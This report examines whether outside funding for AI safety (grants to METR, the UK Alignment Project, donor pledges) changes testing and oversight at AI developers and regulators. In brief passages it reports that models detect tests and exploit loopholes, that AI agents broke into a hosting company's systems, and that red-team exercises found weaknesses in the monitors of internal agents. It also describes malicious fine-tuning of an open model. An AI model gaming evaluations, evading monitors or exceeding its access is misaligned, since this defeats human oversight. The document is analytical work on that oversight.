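# Whether outside funding for AI safety changes assurance practice at AI developers and regulators

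## External safety funding, assurance practice and the steps between them

A small number of companies, known in the field as developers or labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Developers test their own models before release to learn, for instance, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or would evade human supervision. Outside groups also test the models, including nonprofit evaluators such as METR, a US research group, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Regulators, including the European Union's AI Office, have begun to oversee developers by law.

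Little of this outside work earns enough to support itself, so foundations, individual donors, governments and the AI companies themselves pay for it. They hope it will lead developers and regulators to test and oversee models better than they otherwise would. It is unclear how often this happens. A grant can pay for an excellent paper that nobody at a developer reads, or for a test that a developer praises but runs only once.

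Developers also remain free to ignore much of what outsiders find. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, meaning a policy that links dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards they require. Most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to write parts of it into law. Testing before release had also become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so the work that funders pay for is getting harder.

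### The basic terms

*External safety funding* is money, computing power or paid staff for AI safety work that comes from outside the organisation whose practice the funder wants to change. For example, suppose a city charity pays a food-hygiene specialist to spend three months with a small restaurant. The specialist's wages are external funding, but a fridge the owner buys with the restaurant's own income is not.

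*Assurance* is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system and the way people manage it are as safe as claimed. In the restaurant, the cook produces evidence by writing down the fridge's temperature, and an inspector checks it by putting her own thermometer on the shelf.

*Assurance practice* is assurance work that an organisation does routinely and that can alter its decisions. For example, a restaurant has an assurance practice if its cook checks the fridge temperature every morning and throws out the chicken when the fridge is too warm. If he logs the temperature every morning but serves the chicken regardless, the restaurant doesn't have one, because the check never affects what he serves. Nor does it have one if he throws out a single batch after a customer falls ill and never looks at the thermometer again, because the check isn't routine.

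*Conversion* is the process by which funding changes assurance practice. Here it covers every step from the initial grant to the decisions staff make under the changed practice, including those made long after any specialist the grant paid for has left.

Whether funding counts as outside depends on whose practice is in question. The UK government's budget for its AI Security Institute is outside money for the developers whose models the institute tests, but ordinary income for the institute itself. Similarly, when Anthropic pays academics to study model safety, the payment is external funding if the research changes Google's practice, but not if it changes Anthropic's own.

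### Five steps from a grant to a habit

Conversion breaks down into five steps, and a grant can fail at any of them.

| Step | Evidence that it happened | What people often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Money buys skilled people and computing power | Researchers in post who would otherwise work elsewhere; computing hours used | The size of the grant |
| 2. Those people produce a usable finding or method | Someone outside the team runs it on a current model and gets a clear answer | Papers and citations |
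| 3. The developer or regulator gives access and receives the result | A record of which systems the researchers examined, who inside got the result, and when | An announcement of a partnership |
| 4. The result changes a decision or procedure | A dated before and after, such as a delayed release or an added safeguard, with a traceable link to the result | A new policy document |
| 5. The change outlasts the grant | The organisation keeps doing the work with its own staff and budget | A renewed grant |

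In practice, the steps don't always follow the order in the table. Evaluators often need access before they can find anything, and a regulator may change a procedure because of a conversation months before the paper is published. But every step has to happen at some point, so the probabilities multiply. If each step had a 60% chance of success given the ones before it, only about 8 grants in 100 would complete them all. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a funder can be fairly optimistic about each step and still change very little.

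METR is a good example because there is evidence of its work at several of the steps. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors, raised about $38 million for METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). These figures alone don't show how many researchers METR could hire.

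There is more evidence for the second step. METR's *Why donate?* lists work that donors made possible, including a measurement of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, expressed as the time a person would need. That length doubled roughly every seven months over six years. METR and the research group Epoch AI have also built a test in which an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), current agents can finish versions that would take a person weeks. Other people can use such a test on the next model, which they can't do with a general argument about risk.

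Developers give outside evaluators different degrees of access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's assessments. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data or details of model architecture, and METR may disclose what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, has a lower tier of access. It carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. A press release could describe either arrangement as a partnership with an independent evaluator, so the terms of access are better evidence than the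 mere existence of access.

Most claims of success are weakly supported at the fourth step. METR reports that it developed an early version of the idea that developers should scale their safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. This influenced what companies write down, but it isn't evidence that any of them ever held back a model because of its policy. Bengio and colleagues give an example closer to a changed decision. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. To credit outside funding with that change, someone would still have to show that it paid for the tests or the methods behind them, because developers run much of this testing themselves.

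The arrangement at Anthropic is too new to show whether it is a lasting change. To show that, it would have to survive a year in which METR raised little money, and probably a finding that Anthropic disliked.

A changed decision is much stronger evidence than a published policy that a developer takes outside findings seriously. The strength of evidence depends on how much more often it appears when a claim is true than when it is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts at even odds on whether a given developer is serious. If 90% of serious developers publish a safety policy, and 80% of the others do too because a policy is easy to produce and customers like to see one, finding a policy moves the observer from 50% to about 53%. If 30% of serious developers visibly alter a release after an outside finding, compared with 3% of the others, seeing one such alteration moves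 the observer from 50% to about 91%. The rates differ this much because altering a release is a burden that companies with no interest in the finding rarely accept.

By the same arithmetic, the estimate drops only to about 42% if the observer looks for an altered release and finds none, because on these numbers most serious developers would not show one either. Companies also keep many release decisions confidential. Finding nothing at the fourth step is therefore only weak evidence that the funding failed, and funders should not treat it as proof.

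Money spent and papers published are even weaker evidence of a change in assurance practice, because they come early in the chain between funding and practice. Funders control spending and researchers largely control publication, so both can succeed without the developer's involvement.

### Who pays, who chooses the work and who receives the money

The largest recent programme of grants to outside researchers with a clear public record is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. It funds alignment research, which asks how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million and raised the total to £27 million when new partners joined. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.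 The institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, then invited 101 applicants to write full proposals. Its staff helped them improve their budgets, their plans and their explanations of how the work would have an effect. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the proposals, and 60 projects won funding, about one in thirteen applications.

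According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, individual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and come with computing power and advice from the institute's researchers. An even split of the £27 million would give each project about £450,000. The backers include governments (the UK, Canada and Australia), foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, and several of the companies whose models the research is about, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

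OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI stated that its grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could afford. This is plausible because the institute had a pool of reviewed proposals waiting. The arrangement also makes the additional effect of OpenAI's money unusually easy to describe, at least at the first step: some teams near the cut-off got funding they would otherwise have missed.

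Most of the grants fund research that is far from being used in routine testing. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in plain language. A team at Stanford is working on a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so that engineers could better predict what kind of model a training run will produce. For the Stanford work to change assurance at a developer, the method would have to work at scale, and engineers would then have to replace part of a training process that already works. It would therefore be unsurprising if practice had not changed in 2026, however good the research is, and the 60 grants can't be counted as 60 improvements in oversight.

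One structural advantage of the programme is that its funder, the AI Security Institute, also tests models. The institute has recruited over 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models, so grantees don't need a developer's goodwill to get their methods to people who could use them. In a call for an earlier grant programme, the institute told applicants that their research might feed into real testing of models and technical advice on policy. It also runs smaller schemes closer to its own needs, such as the *AISI Challenge Fund*, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on the institute's priority research areas.

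Programmes like this can lapse quickly. The UK government's February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants and said that a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute has since closed applications and called a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though it still expects to run other academic grants. A team that hired researchers on a first-round grant now has to find other funding to keep them.

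The AI Safety Fund is older and smaller, and has closer ties to AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with the Packard and McGovern foundations, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It holds a little over $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, administered the money at first. The first round of grants went to researchers the fund had approached, to develop new ways of testing what models can do, and projects could study only models already on the market, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

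That last rule matters a good deal for conversion. A researcher who can study only released models can still influence the next model or a patch to the current one, but her findings come too late to affect the decision to release, which has the highest stakes.

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The companies' own association now manages grants for research on the companies' models, which bears on how independent that research can be. The fund has made two rounds of grants, and the Forum intends to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

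**Donations to evaluators.** Donors to METR mostly let it choose its own work. Its supporters include foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, pooled donor funds and the UK AI Security Institute. METR has taken no money from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free model use, and it declines gifts from employees of frontier developers. Barnes, who founded and leads METR, described a less strict earlier policy in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. METR was then open to gifts from individual lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding.

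Growth in this kind of giving is easiest to see at Epoch AI, which publishes a dated list of its donors. Epoch studies trends in AI and builds tests of what models can do, so only part of its work is safety assurance in the strict sense. Its main donor is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists general support from Coefficient of $6.9 million in April 2023, $4.1 million in April 2024, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. These grants may cover different lengths of time, so the large increase in 2026 doesn't give an exact growth rate.

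Epoch also earns money from developers. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI and built a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI. In those cases, the customer has a say in what Epoch works on.

Some testing bodies run on public budgets. A legislature or ministry provides the money, and the body's leadership chooses the work within a political brief. The main example is the UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. For developers, this external funding carries unusual weight because the tester belongs to a government that can also legislate.

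Regulators need people who understand AI models, and outside groups can supply that expertise. METR has a contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems, which provides a small part of its income. Epoch AI has consulted for the same office and for a UK government department. Donors funded the years in which these groups built their expertise, though regulators pay for the advice from their own budgets. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors do not subsidise clients. In other cases, a foundation pays for an expert's time or training inside a public body. The funder may then choose the topic or the person, and the regulator decides only whether to accept.

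### Why the question has become pressing

All the sums so far are small compared with what may be coming. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. Earlier in the year, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledge at $37.8 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little more than $8 billion since 2014 across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare.

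About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme under which the company adds its own shares to their gifts, according to Olson (2026) in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Anthropic gives three shares for every one that an early hire donates and one for every one that newer staff donate. TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could add about $53 billion, as UA.News reported in *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. About a fifth of the company's shares are due to go to public purposes, counting the founders, the employees, the match and a new corporate fund, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

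Employees have already donated some of this. Anthropic booked a $2 billion expense in the third quarter of 2026 to match shares that staff donated in August, according to a calculation from the company's filing in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. That match is about 200 times the size of the entire AI Safety Fund. Much of the rest must wait because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the value of a pledge changes with the share price. Donations may also take time to reach a working charity, since many donors use donor-advised funds, which provide tax relief immediately but hold the money until the donor recommends a recipient.

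OpenAI's staff are following a similar path slightly later. After an 18-month delay, the company began letting current and former employees donate shares in November 2025 (Storyboard18, *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay*, 2025). The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI holds 26% of the company, a stake Olson valued at about $130 billion.

Nobody knows how much money will go to safety work, let alone to assurance. Anthropic's corporate fund, which will receive 5% of the shares if stockholders approve, seems an unlikely source. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the effects of AI on workers as the leading example of what the fund might address, and explains that the company keeps safety research inside the business because it also has commercial value. Employees' gifts are a more likely source. TechCrunch's interviews suggested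 that these would go to AI safety research and to charities close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it does the most good, and whose members also care a great deal about global poverty and animals. Even a small share would transform the field, since 1% of the estimated employee pledges and match is $760 million, about twenty times the size of the Alignment Project.

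METR, probably the best-known evaluator, refuses gifts made by these employees or at their direction, so the largest new source of money cannot go directly to the group with the deepest access. Other evaluators may accept such gifts, but they would then be examining companies whose rising share price had enriched their donors. The problem is worse with the company's match, because those shares come from Anthropic itself and are hardly external funding when used to scrutinise Anthropic.

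A shortage of places to put the money may bite sooner than any conflict of interest. Kumar Garg, who heads Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Leicht, in *The Flood*, makes a similar complaint about political giving on AI, where he counts only a handful of groups in Washington that could use the money and expects it either to overload them or to stay unspent. Lobbying and model testing need different skills, so his argument carries over only in part. Testing has a version of the problem all the same: METR's chief executive has said that the group was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, as Business Standard reported in *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

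## Technical staff as the limit on what money can buy

METR's trouble with hiring is part of a wider problem for safety funders. A grant can pay for testing only if someone is able to do it, and the results change practice only if someone at the developer or regulator understands them well enough to act on them. Both jobs require rare skills, and a few very rich companies are bidding for most of the people who have them.

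### Why the recipient needs experts of its own

The idea that a recipient needs its own experts comes from management research. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use, and argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know about the subject. Suppose the hygiene specialist leaves the restaurant a laboratory report showing 100,000 bacteria per gram of cooked rice. A cook trained in food safety would throw out the rice and cool later batches faster, but an untrained cook couldn't tell whether the number was high, and a second report wouldn't help him.

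Cohen and Levinthal's evidence is indirect. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to understand other people's research, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is hard to use. To test this, they combined a survey of research managers with spending data on about 1,700 business units in 318 US manufacturing firms. Research spending tended to rise more with an industry's reliance on basic science, which is harder to use, than with its reliance on applied fields. This fits the theory, but the study measured research spending and didn't trace what firms did with any particular piece of outside knowledge.

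They also argued that an organisation's capacity is more than the sum of what its employees know, because information has to pass from the person who understands it to the person who can use it. A firm can't buy this capacity quickly by hiring consultants, because using complex knowledge takes staff who know both the technical field and the firm's own routines.

If they are right, a funder has two staffing problems. Evaluators need people who can discover something new about a model. Developers and regulators need people who can reproduce the finding, judge how serious it is and change a system or a rule in response. Money for one group achieves little while the other is short of staff. If an evaluator reports 20 weaknesses a year in a developer's monitoring software and the developer's engineers have time to investigate five, a grant that doubles the evaluator's output to 40 reports will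 still lead to only five investigations, though the engineers may choose better ones to investigate.

Developers and regulators probably lack different kinds of staff. Engineers at Anthropic or OpenAI know more about their own models than any outsider, so a developer is more likely to lack staff with the time and authority to follow up on outside findings. A regulator may have the authority but no staff who can interpret the evidence.

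### METR's money and its staff

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Its 2024 tax filing, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows revenue of $13.6 million, nearly all from contributions, and expenses of $8.2 million. The new commitments are about five times the 2024 revenue, but the comparison is rough because donors may pay them over several years. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 also exactly equalled that year's surplus, which suggests that these were its first separate accounts, so the 2024 figures may be incomplete.

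The new money was also well above what METR had recently been seeking. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was seeking about $5 million for each of three main lines of work in 2026, or $15 million in total.

METR had about 35 employees in the summer of 2026. Salaries made up half of its spending in 2024. If that proportion still held and the average salary were $400,000, running a team of 35 would cost $28 million a year, and $71 million would last about two and a half years. To spend it all in one year, METR would need almost 90 people.

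Beth Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but that a shortage of talent limited its growth, as Business Standard reported. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same interview, adds that she would ideally have a team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said in the interview that the shortage already restricted which questions the group could study, particularly about how models reason internally.

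METR offers high salaries for technical staff. A 2026 advertisement offers a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116, with the possibility of much more for exceptional researchers. METR had already advertised a technical post at up to $555,000 in 2024, but the bottom of the range has risen. An older advertisement, from when METR had about 12 technical staff, started at $158,000, and one for research engineers in 2024 started at METR's then minimum of $180,000.

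Actual pay has been lower than these maximums suggest. None of the staff whose pay appears in the 2024 filing received more than about $275,000 that year, including benefits and money from related organisations.

### Scarce experts or rich competitors

An employer that can't fill its posts lacks people who will work for the pay and conditions it offers, though plenty of people may be able to do the work. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR wrote that fundraising constrained its recruiting to some degree because AI companies were raising pay so fast. METR has since received the money but still has trouble hiring. That favours Barnes's view that talent is the limit, at least at the salaries METR has been willing to offer so far.

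METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gave donors a more positive account, crediting "strong interest from candidates" for several good hires between March and June, including researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. Both accounts can be true if many people apply and few pass. Each also suits its audience, because donors like to hear that their money has been used to hire staff, and an interview in the business press is a good place to appeal for recruits.

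Choosing and training people also takes up researchers' time. METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that can include a coding screen, take-home tests, several interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. Existing staff presumably assess much of this and then train the new hires. If METR took on 35 people in a year, every current employee would have a newcomer to look after. A larger grant doesn't quickly raise the number of people METR can absorb.

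The supply of established safety researchers seems to be less of a limit. In its 2026 job advertisement, METR gives priority to the group that runs and improves its existing tests on new models, and values software engineering and finishing projects above research science. In an online discussion, Barnes estimated that only two or three of METR's staff had worked full-time on technical safety research before they joined. Another participant objected that over a dozen had been involved in the field for years, as students, grantmakers or part-time researchers. Even if the objector is right, METR has made evaluators of many people who had not held a full-time safety job.

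But developers want the same engineers and can offer them shares. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI companies, but as a nonprofit it has no equity to give. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled during 2026, so, ignoring dilution, an engineer given $500,000 of shares early in the year would have held almost $2 million worth when the company went public.

Shares attract people even from companies that already pay very well. *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* (Love, Mascarenhas and Metz) linked Google's losses in June 2026 partly to the rare payday that Anthropic and OpenAI could offer before going public. Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic* cites a 2025 analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that engineers at Google DeepMind were nearly 11 times more likely to leave for Anthropic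 than Anthropic engineers were to leave for DeepMind. Anthropic's reputation and rapid growth probably also explain some of that gap.

Shares also make leaving expensive. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, left two months before he would have owned any of his equity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Few people will give up their equity to leave. The pressure to stay may ease after spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees become free to sell their shares. Some will then be rich enough to take a nonprofit salary without sacrifice.

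METR's refusal to take money from AI companies and their employees looks like a smaller obstacle, since METR raised the $71 million under that rule. The rule could become a serious constraint if METR tried to match what developers pay in shares. Paying 35 people an extra $1 million a year each would use up about half of the new commitments in the first year, and the donors best placed to replace that money include the employees whose gifts METR turns down. But the rule may also help METR recruit, because people who leave a developer over safety often want to be independent of it.

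METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that clear regulation might persuade more company employees to join despite the lack of shares. This is plausible, since a legal duty to undergo audits would make evaluators' jobs more secure and their findings harder to ignore. But that duty would also create a market for commercial auditors, who could bid for the same people.

METR seems to be short of technical staff mostly because developers compete for them and, to a much lesser extent, because newcomers take time to vet and train. The best test would be to measure what share of METR's job offers candidates decline, and where those candidates go instead.

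Money may be able to buy AI agents to do some of this labour, since they can already do long software projects when progress is easy to check. METR's progress report found them much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary. An evaluator could therefore give AI much of the work of building and running tests, but would still need people to decide what to test and to notice when a model was cheating. It would also have to check the agents' work carefully, because they might be the same models it was testing.

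Evaluators need more staff as developers give them deeper access. METR has six researchers working inside Anthropic, about a sixth of the team it had that summer. Apollo Research, another evaluator, is putting six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If METR placed six researchers at each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it would have about five people left for all its other work.

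### Moves between developers and evaluators

Some of METR's new staff come from AI developers. In late August 2026 Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's, and in September both explained publicly why they had chosen METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argued that there would be no political will to restrain AI development while no one outside the companies could see the most advanced work. He hoped that showing independent checks were possible would shift companies' incentives. Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He plans to study how training causes misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend, and whether current safeguards against it are good enough.

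These cases show that METR can outcompete much richer employers for a candidate who is worried enough about AI. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because researchers who consider the same move and decide against it rarely publish essays about their decision.

Other researchers have moved from outside organizations to developers, or from one developer to another. Barnes listed from memory the Anthropic employees with long experience in safety research, and her list includes Tao Lin, whom METR's 2024 filing named among its technical staff. The list has about 30 names, roughly ten times the number she counted at METR, though she expected to be wrong about a couple of them. Outlook Business reported that Arthur Conmy, a senior research engineer at Google, announced in June 2026 that he was joining Anthropic to work on safety.

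METR has also hired from other nonprofits. Its listed technical staff include Ryan Greenblatt, previously at Redwood Research, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, previously at Epoch AI. Such moves don't increase the number of experts that donors support, though they may put people where they are most useful.

When a researcher like Benton moves from Anthropic to METR, METR gains someone who knows how a developer's systems and teams work. He can ask for the right records and describe a weakness in terms that the company's engineers will recognise. Anthropic loses someone who could have received outside findings and pressed colleagues to act on them. Since Anthropic employs many safety researchers and METR has only a few dozen staff, the move probably strengthens assurance overall. At a developer with a handful of safety staff, though, one departure might leave nobody who reads an evaluator's report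 closely.

When staff leave a developer to join an evaluator, the developer probably loses some of the people most inclined to take outside findings seriously, which a headcount doesn't show. Steady departures would therefore make the company less receptive to those findings. The evaluator's gain also fades, because inside knowledge of a developer's systems goes out of date within a year or two. A funder who pays for such a move should count only what the researcher achieves outside beyond what she would have achieved by staying.

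### Training programmes and placements in government

Training can increase the number of experts instead of moving existing ones around. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, surveyed people from its first four rounds for its *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024). Of those who replied, 78% were working on AI alignment or on ways to control AI systems, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% working independently.

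However, only 72 people replied, or 46% of the alumni, and those who had left the field had less reason to answer. If none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, the true rate would be about 36%. MATS also selects applicants already keen on the field, many of whom would have entered it anyway. For many of the 29% working independently, the next obstacle may have been finding an employer able to supervise them.

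Other programmes place technical people inside government, where they can help officials understand outside findings. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows federal agencies to borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for up to two years, which can be extended to four. The lending organisation can keep paying some or all of the salary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, recruits and trains fellows to work on AI and other technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon.

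A fellowship gives a public office an expert it couldn't otherwise afford. It also gives critics reason to ask whose priorities the expert brings, which was the main theme of Politico's article.

The number of placements is a weak measure of what these programmes achieve. A fellow who explains technical reports to a senator's staff for a year adds a year of capacity. The gain lasts if the office then hires her, or if she has taught a permanent colleague to read the reports. If the office asks for another fellow instead, the donor is still paying for its technical help. Retention figures should therefore separate fellows hired by their hosts from those who stay in the field elsewhere, who may work at think tanks or AI companies.

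### What aid donors found when they paid for expertise

Aid agencies have spent decades supplying poorer governments with technical assistance, meaning outside experts or training to strengthen an organisation's own work. In *Rethinking Technical Cooperation* (1993), a review of the results in Africa for the UN Development Programme, Elliot Berg found that foreign advisers were often good at completing immediate tasks but much less good at strengthening local institutions. Typically, a resident expert worked beside a local official, who was supposed to learn from him. But the expert answered to a donor that wanted a finished budget or report, and the quickest way to produce one was to write it himself.

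*Technical Assistance and Capacity Development in an Aid-dependent Economy* (Godfrey et al., 2002) reports a similar problem in Cambodia. Donors had driven the choice, design and running of most of the projects surveyed, which made it harder to build local skills. The government was also so short of money that it would struggle to continue the work once a project ended.

Outside experts can pass on skills when conditions are better. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment with 17 textile firms in India. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four more months helping 14 treatment plants adopt better practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock. The six control plants received only the diagnosis. The share of the 38 recommended practices in use rose by 38 percentage points in the treatment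 plants, from about 26% to about 63%, compared with 12 points in the control plants. Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year.

Nine years after the experiment, Bloom, Mahajan, McKenzie and Roberts found that the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they were still well ahead of the control plants (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The most common reasons included a manager leaving and directors having too little time. A funder should therefore worry if a developer's safety practice depends on one enthusiastic engineer. Developers may also have less reason to keep a practice than the textile firms did, because fewer defects meant more profit for the owner, whereas an extra safety check can delay a release.

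Donors have also topped up the pay of local officials. A supplement can keep a good economist in a post she would otherwise leave, but it usually ends with the project, and it gives her colleagues on ordinary pay a reason to look for donor work. The ODI Fellowship Scheme, a British programme that began in 1963, used supplements more carefully. It sent young economists to fill ordinary government posts for two years. The government paid a local salary, the scheme topped it up, and the ministry decided what the economist worked on.

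Many donors went further and set up separate project units, offices that run a donor's project outside the ministry's normal structure and often pay much better. Knack and Rahman (2007), in *Donor Fragmentation and Bureaucratic Quality in Aid Recipients*, cited a World Bank agricultural project in Kenya that paid eight local staff $3,000 to $6,000 a month, while a senior economist in the civil service earned about $250. A donor gains a lot from hiring the best officials for its own project and, when there are many donors, bears little of the damage to the ministry. Knack and Rahman found that, among countries receiving aid, ratings of bureaucratic quality declined more where more donors shared the work. Those countries may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that poaching caused the decline, but a pay gap of at least twelve to one makes that explanation plausible.

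Donors and recipient governments promised in the 2005 Paris Declaration to cut these parallel units by two-thirds by 2010. Across 32 countries, the number fell by about a third, from 1,696 to 1,158, according to the OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2011*.

Donor-funded evaluators can't easily hire staff away from AI developers, which pay more, but they can more easily hire from regulators. A government tester might well leave for a nonprofit that advertises salaries of up to $503,000, and the grant that strengthened the evaluator would then have weakened a government body that needs to understand the evaluator's findings. Funders could reduce this risk by paying for experts to fill ordinary posts at the regulator, as the ODI scheme did, and by agreeing at the start when the regulator will take over the salaries.

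## How AI developers act on outside evaluations

Even an evaluator with plenty of money and staff depends on the developer at almost every stage of its work. It can test a public model without the developer's permission but not an unreleased one, and it needs someone inside the company to read its findings and act on them. The developer can narrow or end the work at several points, and outsiders often can't tell when this has happened.

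### Who controls each stage

The developer and the outside evaluator first agree on what the evaluator will see and what it must keep secret. The developer can refuse the evaluation, or accept it and limit its scope. As late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would spread the staff of a group as small as METR even more thinly.

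Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

Once the evaluator and developer have agreed terms, the evaluator either tests the model or reviews the developer's own evidence. The developer can still limit the work by restricting time and documents. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate, at first for two days on site and eventually for six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The investigators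 had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. More days on site and more investigators would both have helped.

The evaluator normally shows its findings to the developer before anyone else. The developer can then correct mistakes in the findings and start fixing the problems found, but it can also press for gentler wording. A reader who sees only the final text can't tell which happened.

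How to respond is for the developer alone to decide. None of the evaluators discussed here could delay a release or order a fix.

Evaluators need fresh access to test whether a fix worked, so a developer can prevent a retest by not inviting them back. In 2026, METR took part in two three-week exercises, first at Anthropic and later at OpenAI, to find vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the companies' internal AI agents. Both exercises found new ones. OpenAI has since agreed in principle to a broader assessment of its monitoring, although the two sides still had to settle its scope.

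In METR's reviews from 2025 and early 2026, the developer could block publication. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR wrote about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anthropic held a general veto over METR's review of its February 2026 risk report, but it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. That permission mattered because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

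### OpenAI's response to 17 recommendations

The clearest record of a developer's response concerns gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone could download the model and train it further, so OpenAI couldn't withdraw it if it proved dangerous. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as harmful as possible by retraining it, a method called malicious fine-tuning. They wanted to know whether an attacker could push it past the "High" danger threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework.

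OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to criticise the method. METR read a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini, and then questioned the researchers (METR, 2025). Recommendations had to improve the tests or add new ones, concern catastrophic risk, and be achievable within 14 working days. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

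METR made 17 recommendations and later counted how many OpenAI had implemented.

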